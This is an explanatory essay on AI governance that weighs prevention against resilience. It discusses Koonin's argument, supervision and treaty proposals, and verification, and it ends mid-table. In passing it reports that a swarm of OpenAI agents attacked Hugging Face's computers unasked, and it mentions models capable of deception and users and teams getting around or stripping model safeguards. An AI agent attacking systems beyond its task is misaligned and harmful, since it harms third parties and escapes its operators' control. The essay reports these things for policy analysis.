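# Prevention and resilience in AI policy when governments cannot control global AI progress

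## What prevention and resilience mean in AI policy

Prevention and resilience are two approaches to the risks of advanced AI. Prevention covers any policy that affects which AI capabilities companies develop, release or spread, including licences, conditions on release, bans and treaties. Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand, adapt to and recover from harm involving AI, whatever its origin. For example, a law against releasing a model that can help design a pathogen is prevention, while a stockpile of vaccines adds to resilience. The vaccines work just as well if the pathogen's designer used a foreign model, a stolen model or no AI.

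How to combine prevention and resilience is a pressing question for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that developers in the United States and China build most of these models, while the risks are global. Every government therefore has limited control, in that its rules bind only some of the actors able to build or use powerful AI.

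### Five steps from a model to its damage

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five stages, which help show where each approach acts. In development, someone creates an AI capability. In diffusion, the capability becomes available to various users. In use, somebody operates the system in a way that could cause harm, on purpose or by accident. The initial harm is the first damaging event that results, and the impact is whatever follows from it in lives, money or national security.

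The paper's running example is spear phishing, sending a fraudulent message tailored to a particular person. A company develops a general-purpose model that writes convincing prose. The model becomes widely available, and a cybercriminal uses it to write personalised emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. One email gets him into the firm's confidential files, which is the initial harm. He then sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to exploit its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

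A policymaker can intervene before any of these five events. Bernardi and colleagues apply the last three kinds of intervention to this case. The entries below for development and diffusion adapt their general examples to the same case.

| Before this step | Kind of intervention | What it could be in the phishing case |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Prevention | The developer trains the model to refuse such requests, or makes its output easier to recognise as machine-written |
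| Diffusion | Prevention | The developer releases the model in stages, offers it only through its own servers, and cuts off customers who break the terms |
| Use | Avoidance | The manufacturer makes staff names and contact details hard to find; the state makes punishment a credible threat |
| Initial harm | Defence | Staff get anti-phishing training and warnings about suspect mail; sensitive files open only with a colleague's approval |
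| Impact | Remedy | The firm keeps false documents among the real ones; the government gives engineers with the unwritten know-how less reason to work for the foreign buyer |

Adaptation consists of avoidance, defence and remedy. An adaptation measure reduces the harm from a given capability while leaving the capability and its spread unchanged. Adaptation therefore includes some of what people ordinarily call prevention. Police who arrest a phisher before he sends his message have prevented a crime, but the arrest counts as adaptation because it doesn't change the model or anyone else's access to it. Prison sentences come after the damage, but Bernardi and colleagues class them as avoidance because the fear of prison deters people who have not yet acted.

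The scheme's categories are clearest when a person deliberately misuses AI. Bernardi and colleagues also apply the scheme to a gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand more and more high-stakes decisions to AI until no human can oversee them. The categories are harder to separate in this case. Under "defence" they list heavy investment in making AI systems act as people wish, which is mostly work on the models themselves and looks much like a development intervention. Their "remedy" is for agencies to remove harmful AI decision-makers from their roles, which assumes the agencies still can. If the initial harm is irreversible, only the earlier steps can help.

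### Why adaptation has advocates

Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation as well as prevention. Their first argument is that training a model of a given capability gets cheaper over time. In 2020 the computing needed to train GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price, and by the time of their paper 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3. A rule that applies above a fixed level of capability would therefore cover more developers each year, including smaller ones and perhaps eventually private individuals. They consider such broad coverage impractical and undesirable, but concede that a rule aimed only at the current leading models may stay workable for longer. The cost argument is thus strong against a permanent ban on some level of capability,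 but much weaker against supervising the few leading companies. Much then depends on the capability lag, the time between when a capability first appears in a restricted model and when it appears in a widely available one.

They also argue that safeguards fail. Some developers leave them out to preserve product quality, and users find prompts that get around them. If a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters, a small team can remove the safeguards cheaply. Theft and leaks make this possible for restricted models too. Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request.

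The remaining argument for adaptation is that restriction also limits beneficial uses. A developer who removes a model's knowledge of virology makes it less useful to a bioterrorist, but also to a student or a vaccine researcher. Adaptation can sometimes prevent the harmful use without limiting the beneficial ones, because it acts closer to the harm, where they are easier to tell apart.

Other writers also divide the work between prevention and resilience in this way. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes resilience as a complement to controls that make harm less likely but cannot rule it out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that resilience and incident response matter particularly when prevention is difficult, but acknowledges that it is hard to prepare for unforeseen incidents.

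### The comparison with climate policy

Climate policy has long made the same distinction, and Bernardi and colleagues borrow from it. Climate mitigation limits warming at its source by cutting net carbon dioxide emissions. Climate adaptation deals with the warming that happens anyway. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by one of the paper's authors, gives the examples of building flood defences and changing which crops farmers grow. Few people think a government that builds sea walls has given up on cutting emissions. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimates that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance.

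The comparison with climate change makes AI prevention look more effective than it is in one respect. Avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide reduces warming a little, whoever else keeps emitting, so partial restraint brings a partial benefit. With AI, a single developer who publishes the weights of a dangerous model can undo the restraint of all the others, who will have achieved only a delay. The comparison also makes adaptation look easier than it is. Bernardi and colleagues note that AI's part in causing a harm is often indirect, diffuse and hard to predict, far more so than with climate change or smoking. For example, a firm that loses its files to a well-written email may never learn that a model wrote it.

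Road traffic is a more encouraging precedent, though a less clear one. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles kept rising, and the same essay credits crumple zones, seatbelts and airbags, along with speed limits, safety campaigns and changed attitudes to drink-driving. But a crumple zone is part of the car, so its nearest equivalent in AI is a safeguard inside the model, which falls under prevention. The history of the car supports combining prevention with adaptation better than it supports adaptation alone.

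### Adaptation measures and resilience

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to adapt. They describe adapting as a cycle in which a society identifies and assesses risks, works out possible responses, puts the best ones in place and measures whether they work. The measurements show which risks remain, and the cycle starts again. For example, a spam filter is an adaptation measure, and resilience is what allows a society to notice that the filter no longer catches messages written by a new model, find something better and install it. Two countries with identical filters could differ greatly in resilience if only one has the staff and money to repeat the cycle. Even when a society knows about a risk, it may be slow to act. Decades passed between the discovery that smoking kills and the measures that reduced it, and AI is changing much faster than tobacco did.

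*Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience*, published in March 2026 by the American research institution RAND, defines resilience more broadly, as "the ability to withstand shocks, adapt, and recover". Under this definition, withstanding and recovering count in their own right, so a hospital with a good backup generator is resilient to that extent even if it never learns anything from a power cut. RAND proposes resilience as the central goal of public policy on AI. The alternatives it rejects are both passive: the do-nothing approach that governments took to social media and the wait-and-see approach they have taken to AI. Rejecting these does not weaken the case for prevention.

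The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides resilience into four functions: resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it, and adapting so that the next one does less damage. Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" more broadly. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for instance, counts as resistance in the report, but they would class it as avoidance, which is a form of adaptation. The difference is only in terminology, but it can confuse anyone who reads the two together. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) warns that "resilience" could become "an empty buzzword", which seems a fair concern given how many definitions are in use.

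A more serious weakness is the limited evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little concrete research on whether resilience measures work against AI-related harm. Some measures, such as organisations' procedures for responding to cyberattacks, are fairly mature, but tools that detect AI-generated content are still at an early stage. Funding is also uneven. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, awarded seed grants totalling up to £4 million for protecting societal systems. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a set of causes that includes technical work on resilience, but that total doesn't show how much resilience will receive.

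### Transparency and frontier leadership

Two further policies come up constantly beside prevention and resilience, and neither fits wholly under one of them.

Domestic transparency means requiring developers within a jurisdiction to document, disclose and report risks and incidents. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026), a former US under secretary for science, proposes that laboratories operating in the United States keep detailed records of what their models can do, what their safety tests found and what went wrong. A designated government body could read these records in confidence. He prefers this to requiring approval before release. Such duties alone prevent nothing, because a developer can report a danger and release the model anyway. They also do not directly protect anyone, since reporting a risk does not, for example, patch a hospital's software.

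Disclosure provides information that both prevention and resilience need. Bernardi and colleagues want notice of large training runs before a model exists, test results before its release, and then data on how people use it and reports of incidents. If a model is good at breaking into industrial systems, advance notice would give a power company time to prepare and a regulator the chance to try to stop the release. Koonin's proposal leans a little towards prevention because he also sees merit in a supervisor who can require fixes before a problem becomes a crisis, which goes beyond disclosure.

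Frontier leadership is the aim of keeping the most capable AI developers in one's own country or among its allies. Koonin values it because he expects capable AI to arrive whatever any one government does, and he would rather see it come from companies subject to courts, critics and elections. Leadership is in tension with prevention because a country usually leads by developing AI faster. It becomes preventive when a country leads by holding others back, for example by denying them advanced chips. This is a form of nonproliferation, which aims to prevent more actors from acquiring a capability.

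A lead in AI can improve resilience if somebody uses it for defence. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a frontier system that finds and repairs software flaws faster than widely available systems can exploit them. The lead helps only if someone makes the repairs, which being ahead does not guarantee.

Resilience may also affect how well a country competes in AI. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026), writing for RAND, builds on an account of national competition as five races: to develop artificial general intelligence, to adopt AI across the economy, to dominate the global market for it, to apply it in the military and intelligence services, and to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. He argues that countries should be compared over time by the benefit they keep after losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that came second in the technology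 but handled its accidents better could end up ahead. He supports this with hypothetical scenarios rather than measurements, but the argument gives a government that cares mostly about winning a reason to spend money on resilience.

### Rules on use and rules on development

Koonin complains that public debate confuses two kinds of AI regulation. The first governs how people and firms within a country use AI, in areas such as hiring, lending, medical diagnosis and policing. He considers this workable and notes that it is already under way. The second governs the development of increasingly capable models. He thinks no single jurisdiction can determine what capabilities exist, and he argues that confusing the two kinds makes controlling development look more feasible than it is.

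Within the five steps, a rule on use usually counts as adaptation, even though it is a regulation with penalties. Bernardi and colleagues classify limits on automated decision-making in high-stakes fields as avoidance, along with laws against election interference. A government can therefore regulate heavily while doing very little prevention.

Many governments are in roughly that position. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions and found that prohibitions address what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. They write that enforcement then "waits on harm". In their example, a developer's choice of training data and safety tuning determines whether a model can produce sexual imagery of children. If it can, users can generate that imagery wherever the model is available. A ban on making such images does not cover the developer's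 earlier choice.

Rules on release fall between Koonin's two categories. A government can forbid a company to offer a model in the country even if it has no say over how the company built it. Such a ban limits diffusion, so it counts as prevention, but only within that country.

### Two kinds of limited control

Most countries host no frontier developer. Schwab and colleagues call those with more economic or political weight "AI middle powers" and count the European Union among them. They identify frontier developers by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which many laws treat as a rough substitute for capability. Their threshold of 10^26 operations comes from a Californian law, Senate Bill 53. According to estimates available in July 2026, no developer based in any of the twenty jurisdictions had reached it. France and Canada come closest to being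 exceptions, since Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there.

These governments must deal with models from companies they cannot license or tax. Their markets still give them some influence over how firms deploy those models and what developers must show beforehand. So far they have made little use of that influence through binding rules. Only 22% of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues recorded are in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated.

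The United States, by contrast, hosts several frontier developers and could stop one of them from training or releasing a model if Congress wished. It cannot regulate a Chinese laboratory in the same way, or recall an open-weight model that people abroad have already downloaded. The US government therefore has power at the first two steps, but only over some of the actors. Its restrictions at those steps bind its own companies while their foreign rivals carry on, and this imbalance is central to Koonin's case for transparency, stronger defences and American leadership.

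## Koonin's argument for working within limited control

Koonin makes the fullest case for relying on transparency, defence and leadership in a working paper he published in June 2026 with the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. He agrees that the risks of advanced AI are real, but argues that three constraints limit what any regulation of its development can achieve, and that governments should choose policies that can work despite them.

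### Three constraints

The first constraint is verification, or checking that another party is keeping an agreement. Inspectors have had some success with nuclear weapons because satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling can help to detect the enrichment plants, reactors and scarce materials that a bomb requires. Biological weapons leave fainter traces, such as an order for a dangerous DNA sequence, or a state vaccinating its own people before an attack. Koonin thinks AI leaves no such traces. Data centres look much the same whatever they compute, anyone can copy a finished model in seconds, and researchers publish their methods. He writes that training a model with 70 billion parameters on rented servers looks just like forecasting the weather from outside. He concludes that a government can hold developers in its own territory to account but can't limit what the rest of the world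 builds.

This is convincing for small models and for copies of large ones, but less so for training at the frontier. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, counts about five companies in the race, which are physically limited by their need for advanced chip factories, lithography machines, electricity, engineers from a pool of a few hundred, and capital markets that can finance up to $9 trillion of spending in five years. The credit card and cloud account that Koonin says will suffice cannot provide all of these. Koonin's own recommendations also assume that the frontier is hard to reach, because the United States would have no lead to protect if a bedroom could serve as a laboratory.

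Koonin's second constraint is self-interest. States keep agreements until compliance requires a large sacrifice. Limits on AI would require a very large one, since AI brings military, intelligence and economic advantages, and the temptation to cheat would grow as AI became more decisive in war. Open societies would comply openly, while secretive governments could break the rules unobserved. Koonin concludes that an international regime would restrain the most worrying states' competitors but not those states themselves.

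The third constraint is that too many people benefit from AI. Most countries lost little by giving up nuclear weapons, but giving up AI progress would mean worse cancer diagnosis, slower drug development and lower crop yields than people could otherwise have had. Oncologists, farmers, teachers and software developers would all have reason to object, so Koonin expects that no administration could limit AI development indefinitely, whatever treaty it had signed.

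He anticipates the reply that many Americans already dislike AI. In his view, they object to its energy use and to its applications in hiring, policing and the media, but not to American leadership in developing it. The polls that Ferguson cites only partly support this. In one, two-thirds of Americans worry about AI's rapid development and 76% want regulation. In another, two-thirds of people aged 18 to 29 would prefer a slower pace. Local opponents also blocked or delayed at least 48 data-centre projects worth $156 billion in 2025, which restrains development whatever their motives. But people give up nothing by telling a pollster that AI should slow down, and these figures don't show how many would forgo a better cancer test to slow it.

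### Six recommendations

Koonin draws the following programme from the constraints:

1. Admit openly what a policy cannot control.
2. Require domestic transparency through confidential records of tests and incidents.
3. Invest in defence by protecting critical infrastructure, learning to detect and counter hostile AI systems, and securing model weights and supply chains.
4. Keep the United States at the frontier.
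5. Seek international agreements only on narrow uses, where checking is easier and restraint costs little.
6. Fund interpretability research, which tries to work out what a neural network has learned and how it will behave.

Disclosure is the recommendation closest to existing law, since California and New York have both passed transparency acts for frontier developers. Koonin writes that both took effect in 2026, but New York's RAISE Act starts on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, an April 2026 article on the legal site Mondaq. The defence recommendation is much vaguer. Koonin names no budget, responsible agency or order of priority, although defence is supposed to do much of what prevention would have done.

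Koonin's candidates for narrow agreements are bans on weapons that choose and kill targets with no real human say, on using AI to design biological or chemical agents, and on using AI to attack the systems that control nuclear arms. States might well want these bans, but it's hard to see how anyone would check compliance. Koonin himself says that outsiders can't distinguish training a dangerous system from ordinary commercial work, and that applies equally to a system for designing pathogens. His model for such agreements is the screening of DNA orders, which takes place at a company that makes a physical product and works whether or not the customer used AI. This example supports guarding the physical steps towards a weapon more than agreements about AI models.

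Interpretability research has a similar limit. Better tools would help regulators learn what a model might do once they have access to it, but wouldn't reveal a model that a foreign government is hiding.

### Does limited control rule out restraint?

If all three constraints hold, no government can stop capable AI from appearing somewhere, but a government might still be wise to restrain the few frontier firms under its own law. Koonin needs another premise to rule that out, and he supplies it in his case for American leadership. He writes that regulation is "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution" if it slows Western developers without slowing the others equally.

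Whether this is true of a particular rule depends on how far behind the others are and how much delay the rule causes. Ferguson discusses Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic estimated that open-source models, foreign programmes and other actors beyond its control would match it within six to eighteen months. A 30-day government review before release would use up a sixth of the lead if that lead were six months. The actual loss would be smaller, because a company can keep training its next model while officials test the last one. But a ban on training beyond a certain level would use up any lead if it lasted long enough. The premise is therefore a strong argument against a long unilateral halt but a weak one against conditions on release.

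Koonin also objects to making safety tests a condition of release, because he thinks the risks are too broad, the uses of a model are too flexible and the technology changes too fast for such tests to work. This objection would apply even if America had no rivals. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) treat the same uncertainty as a reason to start testing early, because evaluators improve with practice. They also want harder tests, in which evaluators remove a model's safeguards or train it further on the kind of data an adversary might use. Neither paper offers evidence on how often tests catch a dangerous model.

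Governments can also write rules for the frontier without trying to control every developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that statutes cover large AI developers as organisations, instead of particular models or their uses. Such a law would neither restrict a researcher with a cloud account nor protect against one, but it could still regulate the companies whose models are the first to have a dangerous capability.

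### Bank examiners and the threat to leave

The regulatory proposal that Koonin takes most seriously would treat AI laboratories like banks. It appears to come from an op-ed by two Wharton professors, which we know through *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a blog post that quotes the op-ed to attack it.

The professors argue that banks are too complex for legislated rules alone, too important to leave to the market and too dynamic for one-time approval. Bank examiners therefore often work inside the institutions they oversee, where they see information that a bank could not safely publish. An AI supervisor would have similar access. Industry fees could pay for the agency. The Senate would confirm its leaders, the president could remove them, and its expert staff would have some protection from daily politics.

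The blogger replies that examiners failed to prevent the collapse of Silvergate, Signature and First Republic, which had made the basic mistake of borrowing short-term and lending long-term. This shows that supervisors can miss obvious problems, but not that banks would be safer without them.

Koonin objects on different grounds. A bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, which gives its supervisor leverage. An AI laboratory that found supervision intolerable could move abroad, spread its work around or publish its weights. American supervisors also have no authority over developers in other countries.

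*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that supervision is justified only where no other kind of regulation would work, where the aim matters more than the risk of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could achieve the aim. The objection therefore holds if the aim is to control AI worldwide, which supervision could not achieve. But foreign developers would not prevent supervisors from learning what American laboratories are doing and making them fix problems. Koonin in effect accepts this, because his own transparency scheme borrows the examiners' continuous contact, confidential access and power to require fixes. He mostly disagrees with the proposal about how much supervision can be claimed to achieve.

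Events soon provided a partial test of the remaining problem, a company's threat to leave. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers. The US government had ordered it to suspend access by foreign nationals, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, the broadcaster DW reports. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments and the Commerce Department lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nineteen days after it was disabled. Although the government had no charter to revoke, its order took a leading company's best models off the market, and the company stayed and negotiated.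 The dispute was too short to show what a company would do under a permanent burden.

A firm that did want to leave would have trouble finding somewhere to go. Zelikow and colleagues note that the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel dominate the hardware supply chain outside China. Ferguson points out that China can't make advanced chips cheaply at scale because it lacks the best lithography machines. A laboratory that fled American supervision would still have to buy its chips from America's partners or settle for worse ones, and it would need new sources of power and capital. Some of its assets are easier to move. Companies were already considering data centres abroad in 2024, and the best researchers come from many countries.

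Publishing the weights is the more serious threat because it takes minutes and nobody can reverse it. An order that arrives after release is useless, which is a reason to give governments a say beforehand. Koonin's own warning therefore supports requiring approval before release, which he rejects.

In any case, the leading companies don't seem eager to move abroad to escape regulation. By mid-July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published proposals for regulation, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls remarkably similar. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a standards body funded by industry and supervised by the federal government, like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Days later, Bloomberg reported that the Treasury secretary had helped develop a plan for a similar regulator, according to Lawfare. Companies may like rules that they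 expect to shape, so their support doesn't show that the rules would be strict, but it does make them less likely to move abroad.

### What the treaty record shows

Koonin supports the self-interest constraint with the history of climate and arms-control agreements. He says that the Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris agreements all fell far short of their ambitions. This shows that governments promise more than they deliver. But he doesn't show that the agreements achieved little, because he doesn't compare emissions with what they would have been without them.

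By Koonin's own account, nonproliferation slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without preventing it, and it worked where the United States and its allies kept up pressure on particular states. That is a good result for a policy meant to buy time. He also cites violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention as evidence that states defect, but a few pages later he recommends the convention as a model for narrow AI agreements because it is "imperfect and partially violated, but not nothing".

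The record supports him better on speed. Zelikow and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union took eighteen years to reach their first nuclear agreement, the Limited Test Ban Treaty, and did so only after the worst of their confrontation had passed. If rivals can match a dangerous model within eighteen months, a treaty that takes eighteen years will come far too late for that model.

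### When leadership and transparency conflict

Koonin wants American laboratories both to lead and to disclose, but he doesn't say which should take priority when the two aims conflict. The conflict is slight if a company only has to show officials the results of tests it would have run anyway, though he worries in a footnote that such duties can become "compliance theater". The conflict is more serious if a supervisor can demand fixes, because a fix that delays an American model slows only the leader, which Koonin condemns as abdication.

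He wants American laboratories to lead partly because they would work under some duty of transparency. If the government drops that duty to keep them ahead, it gives up part of the reason for wanting them there. His own reasoning therefore suggests that a delay of a few weeks to allow disclosure should usually be worth accepting.

In practice, Washington has gone back and forth. In May 2026 President Trump postponed an order on voluntary reviews of new models, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead. Ferguson reports that Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June, which asked some companies to submit powerful models 30 days before release. The suspension of Fable 5 followed ten days later. Koonin describes the order as voluntary and notes that it expressly rules out mandatory licensing. *What Should Be Done*, an essay written during the suspension, argues that it had nonetheless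 become a licensing regime whose requirements nobody knew, not even the administration. Companies in that position face the delays of prevention but have no published rule to plan around.

Abiri (2025) makes a more general criticism in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, written before Koonin's paper appeared. He attacks what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes safer by dismantling safety oversight in order to dominate AI. Koonin doesn't go that far, since he would add disclosure duties. But a government that adopted only his fourth recommendation and ignored his second would be doing what Abiri describes.

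### Arms control or a defensive coalition

Koonin names two other Hoover papers that share his sense of urgency but reach different conclusions. Ferguson, a historian, thinks the American lead is itself a danger. He compares it to the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. China's leaders might fear an American cyberattack and act first, most obviously by taking control of Taiwan, where nearly all of the most advanced chips are made. He suggests they might not need to invade if they could assert a right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dare Washington to resist.

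He therefore wants détente between the two countries, with an agreement to stop Mythos-level models from spreading. He also wants a binding agreement among the companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. Both are forms of prevention on a scale that Koonin considers futile.

Ferguson partly answers the self-interest constraint by arguing that China has a reason to want limits now because it is behind. But he also recalls that the Soviet Union wasn't ready to discuss limits until it had caught up, which suggests that a country in second place may prefer to keep racing. He doesn't explain how either side would check the other's compliance, and this is Koonin's main objection to any such treaty. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose AI arms control altogether. They begin by arguing that America and China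 are investing so much in AI because it could amplify a state's power.

Zelikow and colleagues, who include the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, propose a defensive coalition that would begin with the United States and Britain. Governments and companies would work out what hostile states could do with the most advanced AI, partly by building dangerous models themselves under tight security. They would use what they learned to develop countermeasures, much as vaccine researchers work with live pathogens. The proposal is close to Koonin's third recommendation, but Zelikow and colleagues explain much more clearly who would do the work. Private companies would do most of it, because no government can match their money and staff.

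The coalition's authors also keep some preventive measures. They want a presumption against publishing the weights of frontier models without independent evaluation. They point out that the Defense Production Act, a US law on industry and national defence, already lets the president claim the chips the work requires and compel firms to take part. They discuss, but don't yet endorse, a group of supplier countries that would share the benefits of AI with states that accept safeguards. They expect restrictions on model weights to "mitigate proliferation, not prevent it", and add that defence matters even more if the restrictions fail. Koonin would move away from prevention because it is weak, whereas they would use what prevention is available and prepare for it to fail.

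Their plan depends on public institutions that can judge the companies' work, and these remain small. Zelikow and colleagues expected the US AI Safety Institute to play a leading role. The government has since renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Ferguson puts its budget at $10 million, less than a top laboratory pays one senior researcher.

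## Proposals for international restraint and whether they can be verified

Koonin opposes most international limits on AI because he thinks nobody could check whether a rival was complying. His view can be tested against proposals made in 2025 and 2026, which range from an open letter that restricts nothing to a draft treaty that would halt frontier development. Some would need far more inspection than others.

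### The case for slowing down now

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that the case for restraint has grown stronger because researchers could now put the extra time to good use. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone much or to attack a computer, so studying them would have taught people little about controlling stronger ones. Current models can do both. He believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to work on safety.

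Two developments changed Amodei's mind. First, AI now does a growing share of the work of building the next AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and he fears it could outpace people's ability to understand the results. Then in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, without being asked to. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked machines. He sees unreleased models, but this is a guess, and he offers no calculation for it. If he is even roughly right, defenders also need time, and slowing the development of the most advanced AI would give them more of it.

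Koonin's point about self-interest assumes that a state gains by racing, but a state that lost control of its own AI would suffer along with everyone else. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models how two players decide whether to race or pause. Their decisions depend on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and how sure they are that the prize exists. Depending on these values, both players pause, both race, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints. In the remaining case, both would rather pause but each fears being cheated, and this is where verification could help most. The model also suggests that a laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and that cutting off its chips doesn't have the same effect. The model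 is a simple game, and it can't establish which case describes Beijing and Washington.

### What each proposal would restrict

The mildest proposal is "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026. They write that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and ask the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they don't call for a pause. The letter therefore doesn't specify who would enforce a pause or what would trigger one. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi reads it as a request to prepare for later coordination and supports it on that basis.

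The signatories turned to government because a company that slows down alone falls behind, even if every company would prefer that all of them slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this problem a prisoner's dilemma.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators would check that the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government help because an agreement among competitors to slow down may break antitrust law. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with China at four levels, which, according to The New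 Indian Express, range from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but the obvious weakness is enforcement. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) shares Koonin's doubts about the comparison with bank supervisors, which Amodei also draws. Karpf argues that bank supervisors are effective only when the government can impose serious penalties. He also doubts that anyone can rely on the industry to restrain itself, and observes that Amodei's worries have not led him to delay Anthropic's public offering.

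By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was calling for a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. He still calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

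Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed such a pause in their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they unveiled on 23 September 2026. The bill would stop advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before deploying it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The ban on superintelligence itself would be permanent. Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

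The threshold for superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's bill is unclear. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from early September, counted as superintelligent any system that could match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. When they introduced the bill, they had raised the threshold to a system that exceeds human performance in most domains, as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* shows. Both versions also cover a system capable of disempowering humanity. The bill would also ban "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving humans or helping to design weapons of mass destruction. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, includes breaking into secured computer systems among the bill's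 criteria. OpenAI's agents did that in July. Read literally, the bill could therefore outlaw systems that already exist, and the new department would have to begin by recalling them.

To address the complaint that an American pause would leave China free to continue, the sponsors' bill would make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban and to use export controls to support it. But the domestic pause would begin at once, whether or not any other country joined. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats won majorities in November, but Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

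The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has drafted a worldwide ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on its technical governance team, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the Californian threshold. They would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations and let others monitor them. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips would have to sit in a monitored facility. The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

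These limits would apply from the start, without waiting for a particular incident or test result, and last until development could proceed safely. An international technical body would check compliance, and member governments would enforce the rules at home. Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would work technically if states adopted it today, but acknowledge that the political will does not exist. The agreement is still the most useful of the proposals for testing Koonin's premise, because it sets numerical limits that an inspector could check.

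### What inspectors could find

Many sceptics judge AI treaties against arms control, in which inspectors count weapons and compare the total with an agreed cap. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that this approach doesn't fit AI, which it describes as a general-purpose capability. In its view, the real contest is over inputs: computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. This is a good objection to a treaty that counts AI systems, but most verification proposals start by counting physical inputs, namely chips, factories and power stations.

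| Method | What it can find | What it misses | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, power and building records | Data centres large enough for frontier training | What the chips are computing; small or scattered sites | Outside researchers already do this |
| Chip accounting | Chips that vanish between the factory and a declared site | Chips sold before the count began; smuggled chips; secret factories | Simple in principle, but no international register exists |
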